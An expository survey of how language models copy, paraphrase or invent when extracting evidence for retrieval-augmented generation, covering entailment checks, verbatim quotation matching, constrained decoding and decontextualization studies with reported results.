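# Faithfulness of evidence rewritten by language models: supported paraphrase, copying and invention

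## Copying, supported paraphrase and invention

Language models often answer questions from documents instead of relying on what they learned in training. A search component finds texts that may be relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer with those texts in its input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) gave this method its name, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and connected a trained text generator to an external store of text. Replacing the store with a newer one updated the system's answers.

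*Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into two stages. In the retrieval stage, the system ranks documents against the question, either by the words they share with it or by comparing numerical representations of meaning. In the generation stage, a language model receives the question and the best-ranked documents and writes a response. Because documents can be very long and are usually mostly irrelevant, many newer systems add a stage between these two, in which a model goes through each document and passes on only the relevant evidence.

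Search agents, in which a language model plans and runs its own searches over many rounds, depend heavily on this extraction stage. *CORE* (2026) reproduces the tool descriptions of one such agent, Tongyi DeepResearch. When the agent opens a document, a separate extraction model reads up to 95,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns the relevant evidence and a summary of what that evidence contributes to the agent's goal. In *Search More, Think Less* (2026), a second model summarizes each web page for the agent, guided by the agent's current goal. A reader model then uses the evidence to answer a question or give a verdict, though a person can also do this. Errors in extraction reach the reader unnoticed unless someone checks the original document.

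In *From Articles to Premises*, Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of this kind for fact-checking. They collected 13,106 articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and selected the sentences in which a journalist had linked to a source. A language model rewrote each sentence to make sense without the surrounding text, which researchers call decontextualization. Reader models then used the results to judge the claim the article had examined. In one of their illustrations, "He took office in 2019" becomes "Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office as President of Ukraine in May 2019". The new version is far easier to find and use, but it adds a month that the original lacks. The model has supplied context if the month appears elsewhere in the article, but has invented a detail if the month came from its training, even though the date is correct.

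Evidence from such a pipeline may be a verbatim copy, which repeats a continuous stretch of the source word for word. It may be a supported paraphrase, which uses different words but says only what follows from the source. Or it may contain invention, which is content that the source does not support, even if it is true.

Designers disagree about how much rewriting to allow. The extraction prompt in *PrimeSeeker* (2026) requires the model to copy sentences exactly and leave the field empty if it has no exact match. In *G-ReAct*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask for evidence that is verbatim "as far as possible", with a rewritten summary beside it. A later step breaks the findings into single facts, permits light compression of the wording, and stores each fact with an exact quotation. However, that quotation comes from the output of the agent's tools. For a visited page, an extraction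 model produces this output, so a quotation that matches it exactly may not match the page.

In some fields, even a perfect paraphrase is unwelcome. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give the example of aircraft maintenance, where staff must follow approved manuals and a reworded procedure may no longer comply. In other fields, the choice between paraphrasing and copying depends on how to recognise a supported paraphrase and whether it is worth having when a copy would be safer.

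### Faithfulness and truth

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for two faults. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, distinguishes text that lacks support in world knowledge from text that departs from the model's input. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls agreement with the source faithfulness and agreement with real-world facts factuality. *FaithBench* gives the example of a passage with the false claim that water has a smell. A summary that repeats the claim is faithful but not factual, and correcting it to say that water is odorless would make the summary unfaithful.

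*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives a less artificial example. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, without giving the year of the election. One system's summary placed the election in 2016, as did the journalist's own. The year is correct, but nothing in the article supports it. Maynez and colleagues call this an extrinsic hallucination, because the material comes from outside the document. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material in the document. For example, another system called Sadiq Khan, then Goldsmith's likely Labour rival, a "former London mayor".

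Estimates of how often unsupported additions are true differ widely. Annotators working for Maynez and colleagues examined summaries of 500 articles and judged over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations to be wrong. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, concluded that much hallucinated content is factual and can supply useful background. The systems in both studies are old, so neither finding is a good guide to the error rate of current models. A more durable result is that Maynez and colleagues' annotators found unsupported content in 76.9% of the journalists' own summaries, which is within the range for the study's four systems (73.1% to 79.3%). Presumably the journalists knew more than the articles contained.

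Maynez and colleagues accept true additions to a summary if they improve it. Evidence is a harder case because it implies where it came from. If a rewrite adds a fact and names the article, readers will attribute the fact to the article, but anyone who follows the citation won't find it there. It is also easier to check a rewrite against its source than against the world, since the checker needs only the two texts. An unsupported addition to evidence is therefore an invention, even if it is true.

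### Entailment and its direction

Tests of support usually check whether one text entails another, meaning that a reader who accepts the first must accept the second. An entailment model estimates the probability that this relation holds.

The data behind such models uses a looser standard than "must". *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) reprints the guidelines for several early data sets. Under one of them, a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Annotators could assume common knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive, but they had to reject a hypothesis if any part of it went beyond what they could infer from the text.

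In one pair from Poliak's survey, a report that a research team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries entails that the team interviewed more than 60,000 adults in those countries. The reverse does not hold, since "more than 60,000" could also mean 75,000. On a strict reading, even the first inference fails because some adults might have been interviewed twice, but the annotators accepted it. In another pair, the statement that the tennis player Boris Becker is a former professional player for Germany does not entail that he is a Wimbledon champion, although he is one. The Wimbledon title is the same kind of addition as the year 2016 in the Goldsmith summary.

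One text can entail another without the reverse being true, so comparing a rewrite with its source takes two checks. The rewrite is supported if the source entails it, meaning that nothing in it is invented. It preserves the original sentence if it entails that sentence, meaning that nothing in the original is lost.

Published work uses "faithfulness" for both support and preservation, which causes confusion. Maynez and colleagues consider how far the document entails the summary, which is support. Sahitaj and colleagues compute the probability that the rewrite entails the source sentence, which is preservation. The rationale is that a rewrite that fills in missing context should be more specific than the source sentence, so it should imply that sentence, but the sentence need not imply the rewrite. However, this check catches only losses, so a high score is no evidence that the added context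 is sound.

A rewrite that copies its source passes both checks. Maynez and colleagues note that a document always entails its own first sentence, so a system could pass a support test by repeating that sentence every time. Copying therefore needs a separate measure. A simple one is overlap, the share of the rewrite's words that also occur in the source sentence. Sahitaj and colleagues combine preservation and overlap in their Decontextualization Faithfulness Score (DFS).

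### One sentence, four versions

Sahitaj and colleagues explain their check with the sentence "The rate doubled in 2016." Suppose it appears in an article about unemployment, and other paragraphs make clear that the rate is the unemployment rate and that the figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency that publishes it. The table compares four possible outputs from an extraction model. Support is measured against the whole article, while preservation and overlap are measured against the single sentence.

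| Evidence | Support: does the article entail it? | Preservation: does it entail the sentence? | Copying: words shared with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The rate doubled in 2016." | Yes | Yes | Verbatim copy (5 of 5) |
| "The unemployment rate doubled in 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics." | Yes | Yes | Not a copy (5 of 13) |
| "The homicide rate doubled in 2016." | No | Yes | Not a copy (5 of 6) |
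| "The unemployment rate doubled." | Yes | No | Not a copy (3 of 4) |

The copy passes both entailment checks but is nearly useless outside the article, because a reader cannot tell what doubled and a keyword search for "unemployment" will not find it.

The second version fixes this, but its "yes" for support depends on which text counts as the source. The source sentence alone does not support it, because that sentence mentions neither unemployment nor the Bureau. An evaluator who compares only the two sentences will therefore mark the best of the four versions as an invention.

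The homicide version gets one word wrong but passes preservation, because if the homicide rate doubled in 2016, then some rate did. A person who knew the article would object that "the rate" means unemployment, but an entailment model given only the two sentences cannot detect the error. Word overlap does not reveal it either, since this version shares a larger proportion of its words with the source sentence than the good rewrite does.

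A statement that drops the year may mislead readers even if the article fully supports it, since they could apply it to a different year. A verbatim copy can have the same fault, as with the fragment "The rate doubled", which also omits the year.

### Five kinds of output

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) classifies outputs more finely, by how each passage, *u*, relates to the quotations it cites, *Q*.

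An extractive output is a quotation, like the snippet under a search result. A quoted output joins clearly marked, word-for-word quotations with a few connecting words. A paraphrased output rewords the quotations but remains equivalent to them (*Q* ⇔ *u*), so it must not add a claim, leave one out or skip a step of reasoning. An entailed output must follow from the quotations but need not be equivalent to them (*Q* ⇒ *u*), so it can drop details and draw conclusions as long as it conveys no more information than they do. In an abstractive output, cited claims must follow from the cited quotations, but the output may also include uncited claims.

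The difference between paraphrased and entailed output can affect whether a question gets answered. One test question was whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, come from the same country. The quoted answer strung together four quotations about the films and their directors, and the paraphrased answer reworded all four, but neither answered the question. The entailed answer began with "No" and gave the two nationalities, a conclusion that follows from the quotations although none of them contains it. A paraphrase can also easily drift from its source. The quotation describes Enrique Dawi as an Argentine film director and screenplay writer, but in the paraphrase he "was recognized for his contributions to Argentine cinema", which the quotation does not support.

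Worledge and colleagues interpret every quotation in the context of its original text, so "The rate doubled in 2016", cited from the article about unemployment, already refers to the unemployment rate. A rewrite that spells this out counts as a paraphrase. Adding the Bureau of Labor Statistics would require a second quotation. The version without the year is entailed by the quotation but is not a paraphrase of it. The homicide version, if it cites the sentence, fits none of the five definitions, because even an abstractive output may not cite a quotation for a claim that does not follow from it. For quick judgements they adopt a test from earlier work, which asks whether it is truthful to say "According to *Q*, *u*". An invented claim fails this test even if it is true.

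In their scheme, a supported paraphrase, as defined earlier, can be either paraphrased or entailed, and the two differ in preservation. In their human study, people seemed to find the more abstractive outputs more useful but took longer to verify them.

### Whether rewording helps

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, give a reason to doubt that paraphrase is worth the risk. They kept the retrieved documents fixed, varied only the form in which four reader models received them, and measured accuracy on 2,391 questions. The forms included selected passages, summaries and versions with every paragraph reworded. For three of the four models, accuracy depended mainly on whether the answer was still in the text. One reworded version kept the answer in 99.2% of the documents that had contained it, and a reader model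 scored 81.2% with that version, compared with 81.3% with the originals. Rewording alone did not improve accuracy for the three models, but the fourth, Mistral-Nemo, gained about three points from one of the two paraphrased versions.

Sahitaj and colleagues, by contrast, found that rewritten sentences worked better than verbatim ones for search and verdicts. The most likely explanation is that the two studies changed different things. Ross and colleagues reworded whole pages, so every version kept the surrounding context. In the fact-checking study, the reader model received verbatim sentences without the rest of their article, and the rewrites restored some of that context. If this is right, rewrites are useful because of what they add, but the additions are also where invention can occur.

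## Checking evidence that is quoted word for word

An extraction model can avoid the risks of rewriting by quoting the source word for word. Ordinary software can then search the source for the quote, which is faster and more certain than estimating whether the source entails a rewrite.

Each quotation must be searched for in the source because a language model generates quotations in the same way as any other text, so the quoted words may not be there. In early 2025, BBC journalists reviewed AI assistants' answers, including their use of BBC articles. Nieman Lab reported that 13% of the quotations from those articles were altered or did not appear in the article cited. The best current models copy much more accurately, but even an exact quotation may support only part of the claim beside it. A full check therefore tests whether the claim has a quotation, whether the quotation matches the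 source, and whether it supports the whole claim.

### Finding a quotation for each claim

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran all of these checks on fourteen models. They had a language model write three questions about each of 74 subsections from four clinical guidelines, which covered blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. Of the 222 questions, a third asked for a fact, a third described a patient, and a third asked how to discuss a decision with a patient. A single search chose the guideline sections for each question, so every model worked from the same text.

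The models were instructed to answer in two or three short sentences and to follow each claim with a marker containing the name of a guideline section (the source) and a short verbatim quotation from it. Software then removed the markers and split the answer into sentences, and a language model picked out the sentences that contained a checkable clinical claim. Each quotation counted only towards the nearest claim before it.

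Eleven of the fourteen models attached a quotation to more than 92% of their claims. The other three, all small models, scored lower for different reasons. GLM-4.7-flash (66.1%) sometimes gave no quotation at all. Claude-haiku-4.5 (74.8%) tended to add an unquoted remark at the end, for instance about how strongly a guideline recommended a blood pressure target. GPT-4.1-mini (49.6%) often put all its quotations after the last sentence. Its score rises to 86.3% if each quotation can count towards up to five preceding claims, but readers would have to work out which quotation belongs to which claim.

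### Matching the quotation to the source

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of match. An exact match repeats a stretch of the source character for character. For a normalised match, the software first converts both texts to lower case, makes dashes, quotation marks and spaces uniform, and removes reference numbers, bullets and table formatting. In an elided match, the quotation may skip words if an ellipsis marks the gap. The software looks for the fragments on either side of the ellipsis in their original order, ignores any fragment shorter than ten characters, and requires at least two to remain.

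Suppose that an article on unemployment contains the sentence "The unemployment rate – after years of decline – doubled in 2016."

| Quotation from the model | Result |
|---|---|
| "doubled in 2016" | Exact match |
| "the unemployment rate - after years of decline - doubled in 2016" | Normalised match |
| "The unemployment rate ... doubled in 2016" | Elided match |
| "The unemployment rate doubled in 2016" | No match |

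The last quotation fails the word-for-word check because it leaves out words without marking the gap, yet everything in it follows from the source. A failed match shows that the text is not a verbatim copy, but the text may still be a supported paraphrase.

The choice of matching rule can change a model's score considerably. Only 44.8% of claude-haiku-4.5's quotations were exact, but another 23.9% matched after normalisation, and a few with elisions brought the total to 69.0%. The looser rules made little difference for claude-opus-5, since 99.5% of its quotations were exact. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates answers to veterinary questions, reports a similar effect. GPT-5.4 often uses ellipses, and its match rate rose from 80% to 93% under a rule that allowed for them.

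Some systems label a quotation "exact" even when it differs from the source. The checker in *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) compares the quotation with each whole passage and labels it "exact" if their similarity is at least 0.8. Similarity is twice the matching length divided by the combined length of both texts. A copy of an entire passage with one number changed could easily pass, while a perfect quotation of 100 characters from a passage of 1,000 scores only about 0.18 and would be labeled a misquotation. A checker that searches for the quotation inside the passage avoids both errors.

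*OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether scientific papers are novel, also accepts approximate matches, where as few as 60% of the tokens in a stretch of text may agree. A quotation with a wrong number or a missing "not" can therefore pass. However, if the system cannot find a quotation in the paper cited against a claim of novelty, it withdraws its judgement that the paper refutes the claim.

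*VetScore* used a language model to sort unmatched quotations into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications. For most models, the first two categories made up most of the unmatched quotations. Mistral Small 4 was the exception, with only 42% of its quotations exact, about 23% paraphrased, and more than 14% wholly or partly fabricated. Discarding every unmatched quotation will therefore lose some good evidence, but accepting near matches may let fabrications through.

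Copying errors were much more common in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, a study of Czech and Slovak by Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025). They gave a range of models 186 pairs of a claim and a text, and asked for the shortest passages that directly supported the claim. They counted an output as invalid if any passage in it did not appear word for word in the text. The worst model, Mixtral 8x7B, produced invalid output for 61.8% of the pairs. Larger models generally did better, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had the lowest error rate. But Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters made about as many errors as DeepSeek-R1 with 685 billion, and gpt-oss-120b did unexpectedly badly.

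Some of these errors are tiny. In an example from Jarolím and colleagues' presentation of the study, a model changed "1 billion dollars" to "1 billion dollar". The presentation also explains the drawbacks of the obvious alternatives to copying. A model could give the start and end positions of a passage, but earlier research found that GPT-4 often gave positions that did not match the intended text. It could instead mark the passage with tags, but then it would have to reproduce the entire document.

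These models are older than most of those in the clinical study, and the task was in different languages, so the error rates are not directly comparable. Together, the results suggest that a designer can expect a strong current model to copy English text accurately, but should measure accuracy when using a small model or another language.

### Whether the quotation supports the whole claim

After the matching step, Zhang and colleagues gave a language model the question, the claim and its matching quotations, and asked whether the quotations supported all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicted it. The model's ratings agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The table shows the share of claims that remained after each step for six of the fourteen models. Its last column includes claims that gained full support when a later search added quotations.

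| Model | Has a quotation | Quotation matches | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| kimi-k3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
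| gpt-4.1-mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The low scores have different causes. Many of claude-haiku-4.5's claims failed because they had no quotation or an inaccurate one. Almost none of claude-opus-5's claims failed for that reason, but its quotations usually covered only part of the claim. A test that checked only copying would rank claude-opus-5 among the best models, even though a reader could confirm barely a third of its claims from the quotations alone. The gap between claude-opus-5 and gpt-5.4 persisted in two repeats of the experiment, in which claude-opus-5 scored 43.4% and 43.2% and gpt-5.4 scored 81.3% and 78.5%.

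The researchers divided the shortfalls into four types:

- An *unsupported addition* is a point that the quotation does not mention.
- *Strength inflation* turns a cautious recommendation into a firm one, such as "reasonable" into "should".
- *Scope inflation* extends a statement about one group of patients to a wider group.
- A *causal upgrade* presents an association as a cause.

Additions accounted for 347 of claude-opus-5's 401 shortfalls, compared with 40 cases of strength inflation, 9 of scope inflation and 5 causal upgrades. In one of its answers, the claim was that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation supported the dose and purpose but did not mention 12 weeks.

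Such an addition may come from elsewhere in the guideline rather than being invented. To check, the researchers had a language model search the sections that the answering model had read and copy out any text that would complete the support. Software then confirmed that the new quotations matched the source. The search found such text for 316 of the 345 partly supported claims from claude-opus-5 that contained an addition, which raised that model's share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. The second figure may be somewhat too high, because the software checked only the wording of the new quotations, and the searching model decided whether they were sufficient. Still, the result suggests that most of the additions came from the guidelines and that the main fault was in the choice of quotations.

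The original prompt was partly responsible because it asked for a "SHORT verbatim passage". When the researchers asked instead for a passage that supported every point in the claim, claude-opus-5 rose to 54.0% and gpt-5.4 to 88.2%. Quotations became 27% longer on average across the fourteen models. But gpt-4.1-mini fell from 13.2% to 8.3% because it attached even fewer matching quotations.

Long claims are also harder to support in full, and claude-opus-5 wrote more of them than gpt-5.4. But even among claims of fewer than 25 words that had a matching quotation, the quotations fully supported 59.3% of claude-opus-5's claims and 81.0% of gpt-5.4's. A designer could ask for shorter claims and fuller quotations, but would still need to check whether each quotation supports its claim, separately from checking the quotation's wording.

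A claim that the guideline fully supports can still be medically wrong, since the guideline itself may be out of date. The study also used questions that the supplied guidelines were known to cover, so results could be worse when the evidence is missing.

### Forcing a model to quote exactly

A system can prevent the model from generating inexact quotations instead of checking them afterwards. Signé and colleagues do this with Constrained Hybrid Decoding (CHyD), which lets the model write freely outside square brackets but only copy from the passages retrieved for the question inside them.

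At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the system draws the next token from them. CHyD changes the scores while the model is quoting:

1. The model writes normally until it generates an opening bracket, which switches on extraction mode.
2. The software takes the tokens generated since the bracket and finds every place in the passages where that sequence occurs. It collects the tokens that come next in those places into a set, *F*. At the start of a quotation, any token in the passages is allowed.
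3. The software leaves the score *l*(*v*) of a token *v* unchanged if *v* is in *F* or is a closing bracket. It sets the score of every other token to −∞, which softmax converts to a probability of zero.
4. The model generates one of the remaining tokens, and the software repeats steps 2 and 3 until the bracket closes. If the passage ends and no continuation exists, the software closes the bracket itself.

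Suppose the only date in the passages is "August 2, 1955" and the model has written "[August". It can continue with "2," or close the bracket, but it cannot skip to "1955" or write "July". Every permitted token extends a sequence that already exists in a passage, so the finished quotation must exist there too.

The technique is older than CHyD. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a system that also blocked any token that would not continue a stretch of the source, but only while the model was quoting.

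Signé and colleagues compared CHyD with two other methods on three small open models. SEMQA asks the model to put quotations in brackets but does not restrict what it writes inside them. NEST copies stretches of the retrieved text, mainly to speed up generation. The table gives the range across the three models, with each figure averaged over four sets of questions. ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording and word order of an answer match those of a reference answer.

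| Method | Quotations found exactly in the source | Quotations identical to the correct answer | ROUGE-L | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMQA | 63.9–87.1% | 20.1–32.8% | 0.435–0.472 | 1.3–1.6 |
| NEST | 91.3–99.0% | 4.0–9.5% | 0.409–0.466 | 2.9–4.6 |
| CHyD | 98.5–100% | 21.4–32.6% | 0.444–0.461 | 2.8–3.1 |

CHyD's advantage over SEMQA was largest on a set of medical questions with long source texts, where 99.2% of CHyD's quotations were exact with the Mistral-Nemo model, compared with 37.1% of SEMQA's. In another evaluation, a passage described a personality test as "open to anyone irrespective of experience", which SEMQA misquoted as "anyone in the general public".

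CHyD appears to lose little fluency compared with SEMQA. Its average ROUGE-L score was 0.002 lower with Llama 3.1, 0.011 lower with Qwen3, and 0.009 higher with Mistral-Nemo. The loss was larger in some settings, such as 0.034 for Mistral-Nemo on the long medical answers. However, ROUGE-L only roughly indicates how well an answer reads, and the study did not ask people to judge the answers. CHyD was clearly slower, taking 6.0 to 6.6 seconds to answer the medical questions, compared with 1.6 to 2.5 seconds for SEMQA.

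The guarantee applies only after extraction mode starts. It does not start if the model never opens a bracket, or if the model generates the bracket as part of a longer token such as "[S", which the software does not recognise as the signal. The model then writes the supposed quotation without restriction. Most of CHyD's few inexact quotations arise this way.

The method also does not ensure that the model quotes the right passage. One of NEST's answers marked "be", "traffic controller" and "of experience" as copied text. All three were in the source, but none was the evidence for the answer. CHyD was much better at finding the evidence, but the restriction did not always help. When the researchers added four irrelevant passages to each question about aviation and space, 98.6% of CHyD's quotations with Mistral-Nemo were exact. However, they shared fewer words with the correct answers than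 SEMQA's did (an F1 score of 0.390 against 0.516, where 1 is a perfect match).

### Finding the right passage

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) presents FullCite, a system that follows each claim with a document identifier and a verbatim quotation. They tested it with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, on three sets of questions: ASQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and ExpertQA (32 fields). They scored the choice of document and the choice of passage separately against reference annotations, on an F1 scale from 0 to 100.

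With prompting alone, Qwen3-8B scored 58.1 for documents on BioASQ but only 6.2 for passages. On ExpertQA, it scored 56.4 for documents and 5.6 for passages. A citation to the right document is therefore weak evidence that the quotation beside it is correct. The passage scores may understate performance a little, because a model gets no credit for a different passage that supports the claim equally well.

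The researchers tried two remedies. The first was constrained decoding, with up to three new attempts if the output broke the rules. The second let the model write freely and then repaired its quotations. When a quotation did not match the cited document, software found the most similar passage in that document and substituted it if the overlap was at least 0.7. Overlap is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

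In one example, the document referred to "culturally responsible learning environments" and the model wrote "responsive". Constrained decoding would have rejected the quotation at that word, whereas the repair step restored the original. However, a repair can hide an unsupported claim. If the claim depends on the word the model got wrong, the corrected quotation no longer supports it, so the support check should come after the repair.

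On ASQA, repair raised Qwen3-8B's passage score from 12.8 to 61.9, and constrained decoding raised it to 55.1. The gains were smaller on BioASQ, where the same model reached 24.2 with repair and 17.4 with constrained decoding. Gemma's BioASQ score fell from 28.8 to about 21 with either method. Accurate copying was evidently only part of the difficulty. The models also tended to cite documents near the start of their input. With prompting alone, 81.8% of the citations on BioASQ were to the first two of five documents.

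Stricter rules also produced more refusals. On ASQA, the system refused 56.6% of questions with constrained decoding and 41.7% with repair, compared with 0.2% with prompting alone. The researchers suspect that many of the documents lacked an explicit statement to quote. If so, some of these refusals were appropriate, but they show how often a system may be unable to answer if it can use only evidence it can quote.

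A simpler method did better than FullCite on ASQA, with a passage score of 75.1. It wrote the answer first and then used a search tool to find supporting sentences in the documents. Software copied these sentences, so they were always verbatim. The method was weaker on BioASQ, where it scored 16.8.

### Exact quotations that mislead

A quotation can match its source and appear to support a claim, yet still misrepresent the source. Worledge and colleagues found an example in an answer about the right to property under India's constitution. The answer quoted "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right" from a web page, but the page did not present this as true; it was one of several statements in a multiple-choice question. For answers that consisted of quotations in their study, citations failed to support claims only when the words were taken out of context.

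Joining several quotations can also mislead readers. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) studied summaries made entirely of sentences or fragments copied from news articles. One article reported that climbers leave thousands of pounds of trash on Mount Everest, that an Indian army team planned to remove some of it, and that more than 200 climbers had died trying to reach the summit. One summary placed the fragment "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", which suggests that they died while collecting litter.

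Both fragments are exact, in their original order, and each longer than ten characters, so with an ellipsis between them they would pass the clinical study's rule for elided matches. A stricter rule could limit the distance between fragments or require them to come from the same sentence, but even a short gap can leave out a "not".

Another summary of the same article left out the sentences about trash but kept the sentence after them, which begins "That's why". Readers would conclude that the army team was going because most climbers fail to reach the top. Each sentence is unaltered, but "that" now refers to something else.

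Four annotators examined 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 systems from 100 articles, and found at least one of five types of problem in 30.3% of them. The most common was a word such as "he" or "that" with no clear reference (15.4%), followed by a broken connection, such as a sentence that opens with "but" and has nothing to contrast with (10.7%). In 3.9% of summaries a word referred to the wrong thing, in 1.1% the text implied a false connection, and 4.9% were misleading in some other way. The systems are old and most selected whole sentences, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. However, any method that removes text from its context can cause the same errors.

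Entailment tests are poorly suited to finding problems such as an unclear "he" or a stray "but" in a summary. By the study's definitions, the source still entails such a summary, so it would pass the test even though it may mislead. The best of five existing automatic measures had a correlation of 0.37 with the annotators' overall judgements, and FactCC, which uses an entailment model, had one of 0.11.

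Zhang, Wan and Bansal therefore built a measure called ExtEval that looks for the problems directly. It checks whether pronouns and phrases such as "the team" refer to the same thing in the summary as in the article, whether linking words appear without the sentence they depend on, and whether the summary's tone differs from the article's. Its correlation with the annotators' judgments was 0.54. It identified only 28 of the 60 summaries in which a word referred to the wrong thing.

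The researchers then tried to repair those 28 summaries with a program that replaced the misleading word or phrase with the article's first mention of what it referred to. It repaired 16 of them. The corrected text was clearer than the exact quotation but no longer matched the article word for word.

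## Deciding what a rewrite may add and leave out

Replacing a misleading "that" is a very small rewrite, and many sentences need more. A copied sentence can be useless outside its source if it contains pronouns, dates such as "last year" or unnamed bodies such as "the agency", just as "The rate doubled in 2016" is useless if the reader can't tell which rate it means. A rewriting model can fill these gaps, so the designer has to decide what it may add and what it may drop.

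Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, gave a definition of the task that later work still uses. For a sentence *s* in a context *c*, the text before it, a rewrite *s′* is valid if a reader can interpret it with no context and it has the same truth-conditional meaning that *s* had in *c*. Truth-conditional meaning is what must be the case for the sentence to be true, including whom "their" refers to, but not what a speaker merely implies. Suppose someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup and hears "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". The rewrite must name the team and the competition, but it need not add that Croatia has never won, which the reply only implies. *Get the gist?* (2023) explains that summarization is a looser task because a summary does not have to make sense without its context.

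Annotators for Choi and colleagues could replace pronouns and incomplete names, delete linking words such as "therefore", and add phrases that the context implied, such as "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival". They could also add background that made a sentence much easier to read, such as "an English naturalist and biologist" after Charles Darwin's name. Strictly, such background goes beyond the definition because it makes a claim that the original sentence did not, so it needs its own support.

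Some sentences cannot be made to stand alone with small edits. Of the Wikipedia sentences that Choi and colleagues used for training, 60% could be made to stand alone this way, 31% already did, and 9% could not. For instance, "The metals' ratios are even greater" takes nearly all its meaning from the sentence before it. A pilot study found news and literary text much harder than Wikipedia, so 9% is probably too low for journalism.

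The definition also assumes that the time and place of reading stay the same, which is why "thus far" can remain in the Croatian example. This assumption fails if people search a store of evidence years after it was written. A rewrite for such a store should replace "thus far" with "as of" and a date, if the source gives one.

### Standing alone with as little added as possible

Most sentences can be validly rewritten in several ways. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) use two criteria to choose between rewrites. A fact must stand alone (decontextuality), with as little added information as possible (minimality). They apply these criteria to atomic facts, the single statements into which fact-checking systems often split a longer answer.

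In one of their examples, "she" won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because a document about a namesake could then appear to confirm the statement. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" identifies the person. Adding her birth date and club would be a mistake, because few documents about her mention them, and a document that omits them cannot confirm the whole statement. Formally, if *E*(*m*) is the set of documents that fully support a rewrite *m*, the best rewrite is the one with the largest *E*(*m*) among those that stand alone. The number of supporting documents matters less for evidence, which comes from one known source, but every added detail is still one more thing that can be wrong.

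Gunjal and Durrett measured the cost of excess detail in a controlled experiment:

1. They split ChatGPT answers into atomic facts, and GPT-4 Turbo rewrote each fact to stand alone. They compared a simple prompt with a more restrictive one from an existing fact-checking system, SAFE.
2. An entailment model picked out rewrites that also contained a second fact. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018", which also says that the album is a compilation.
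3. A language model wrote an article that supported the other facts in the answer but not the extra one.
4. A checking model compared the article with the original fact and with the rewrite. The researchers counted the cases in which the fact passed and the rewrite failed.

This happened for 3.9% of facts with the SAFE prompt and 13.4% with the simple one. Some of the extra details were needed to identify the subject, and excluding those cases leaves 1.7% and 9.6%. Each article was written to omit the extra detail, so the figures show how many rewrites are vulnerable, not how many would fail in practice. Still, a machine-written biography can contain dozens of facts, so several may be vulnerable.

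A second experiment tested for the opposite fault, adding too little. It used 726 claims from machine-written biographies of people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on a document about the right person. Gunjal and Durrett also reviewed by hand 25 rewrites from each method, including their own, which they call molecular.

| Version of the claim | Correct verdicts | Average words | Minimal and clear | Too much added | Still ambiguous |
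|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rewritten | 68.7% | 7.6 | – | – | – |
| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 15.6 | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| SAFE prompt | 73.4% | 9.9 | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| Molecular | 74.7% | 15.0 | 52% | 24% | 24% |

All three kinds of rewriting improved the verdicts. The simple prompt improved them most, but it added too much in more than half of the reviewed cases, which measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed. The simple prompt is still used, for example in *DecMetrics* (2025). The molecular method seems to balance accuracy and added content better, though the 24% figure represents only six of 25 claims.

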